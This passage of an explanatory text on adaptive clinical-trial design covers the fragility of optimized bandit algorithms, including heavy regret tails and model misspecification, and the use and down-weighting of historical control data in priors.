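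Rules that need no prior still depend on a model of the rewards. Lin Fan and Peter Glynn showed in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021) that policies that match the Lai–Robbins bound have a small but significant chance of very high regret. For normal rewards, the probability that regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x, for x up to order H. The variance of the regret therefore grows as a power of H, even though its mean grows logarithmically.

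The usual cause is a run of poor early results from the best arm. An optimised policy explores just enough to keep expected regret low, so it may then neglect that arm for a very long time. The tail is lighter for success-or-failure arms, but still falls only as a power of H. With success rates of 0.3 and 0.5, KL-UCB would neglect the better treatment for most of the trial if that treatment failed on about its first ln(H)/0.357 patients. The chance of this is about H^(−1.94), which is negligible here, but it becomes much larger when the two success rates are close.

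Fan and Glynn also found that a slightly wrong reward model can make expected regret grow much faster. In the blood-pressure example, suppose a rule is optimised for noise with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg but the true value is 12. Unlucky early averages are then more common than they would be at 10 mmHg, so expected regret grows roughly as H^(1 − 10²/12²), or H^0.31, instead of ln(H).

A success-or-failure result cannot have more variance than its success rate implies, but results may be correlated, for example if an infection on the ward affects several patients in a row. Ten correlated results can contain less information than ten independent ones, so the rule's margins again narrow too soon. Fan and Glynn propose widening the margins, which makes very high regret less likely and protects against some errors in the model, but increases expected regret when the model is right.

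### A prior from historical controls

Doctors have often used the control treatment for years, so the hospital may have data to inform at least one of the two priors. Suppose the control worked for 30 of 100 patients in an earlier trial. Adding these results to a uniform prior gives Beta(31, 71). The design can then use fewer patients to learn about the control, and the final analysis can include the old results. With 20 current patients on the control and 128 on the new treatment, including the 100 earlier patients reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.112 to 0.061, which is lower than equal randomisation achieves without them.

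However, the earlier patients may differ from today's. Suppose better general care has raised the control's success rate to 40 per cent, the same as the new treatment's. Combining old and new controls gives an average success rate of 31.7 per cent, which makes the new treatment look 8.3 percentage points better. With fixed groups of 20 and 128, a test meant to have a 5 per cent type I error rate would wrongly favour the new treatment about 36 per cent of the time.

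Old records can also mislead the doctor during the trial. Suppose they show 50 successes in 100 patients, but the control now works for only 30 per cent and the new treatment works for 45 per cent. Once she has a good estimate for the new treatment, she will prefer the control. Its posterior mean will fall to 0.45 after about 34 more patients receive it, with about five fewer successes than if they had received the new treatment. The opposite error can last longer. If the records show a rate of 30 per cent but the control now works for half of patients, she may never use it and so never discover that it works better.

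One compromise is to give the earlier patients less weight. At one tenth of their full weight, 30 successes and 70 failures become 3 and 7. The standard error is then 0.095 instead of 0.061, but the type I error in the example falls from 36 to about 7 per cent. For the overrated control, the correction takes about 4 patients instead of 34. Choosing the weight requires a judgement about how similar the two groups of patients are. Investigators can test that judgement against current results if they give some patients the control throughout the trial.
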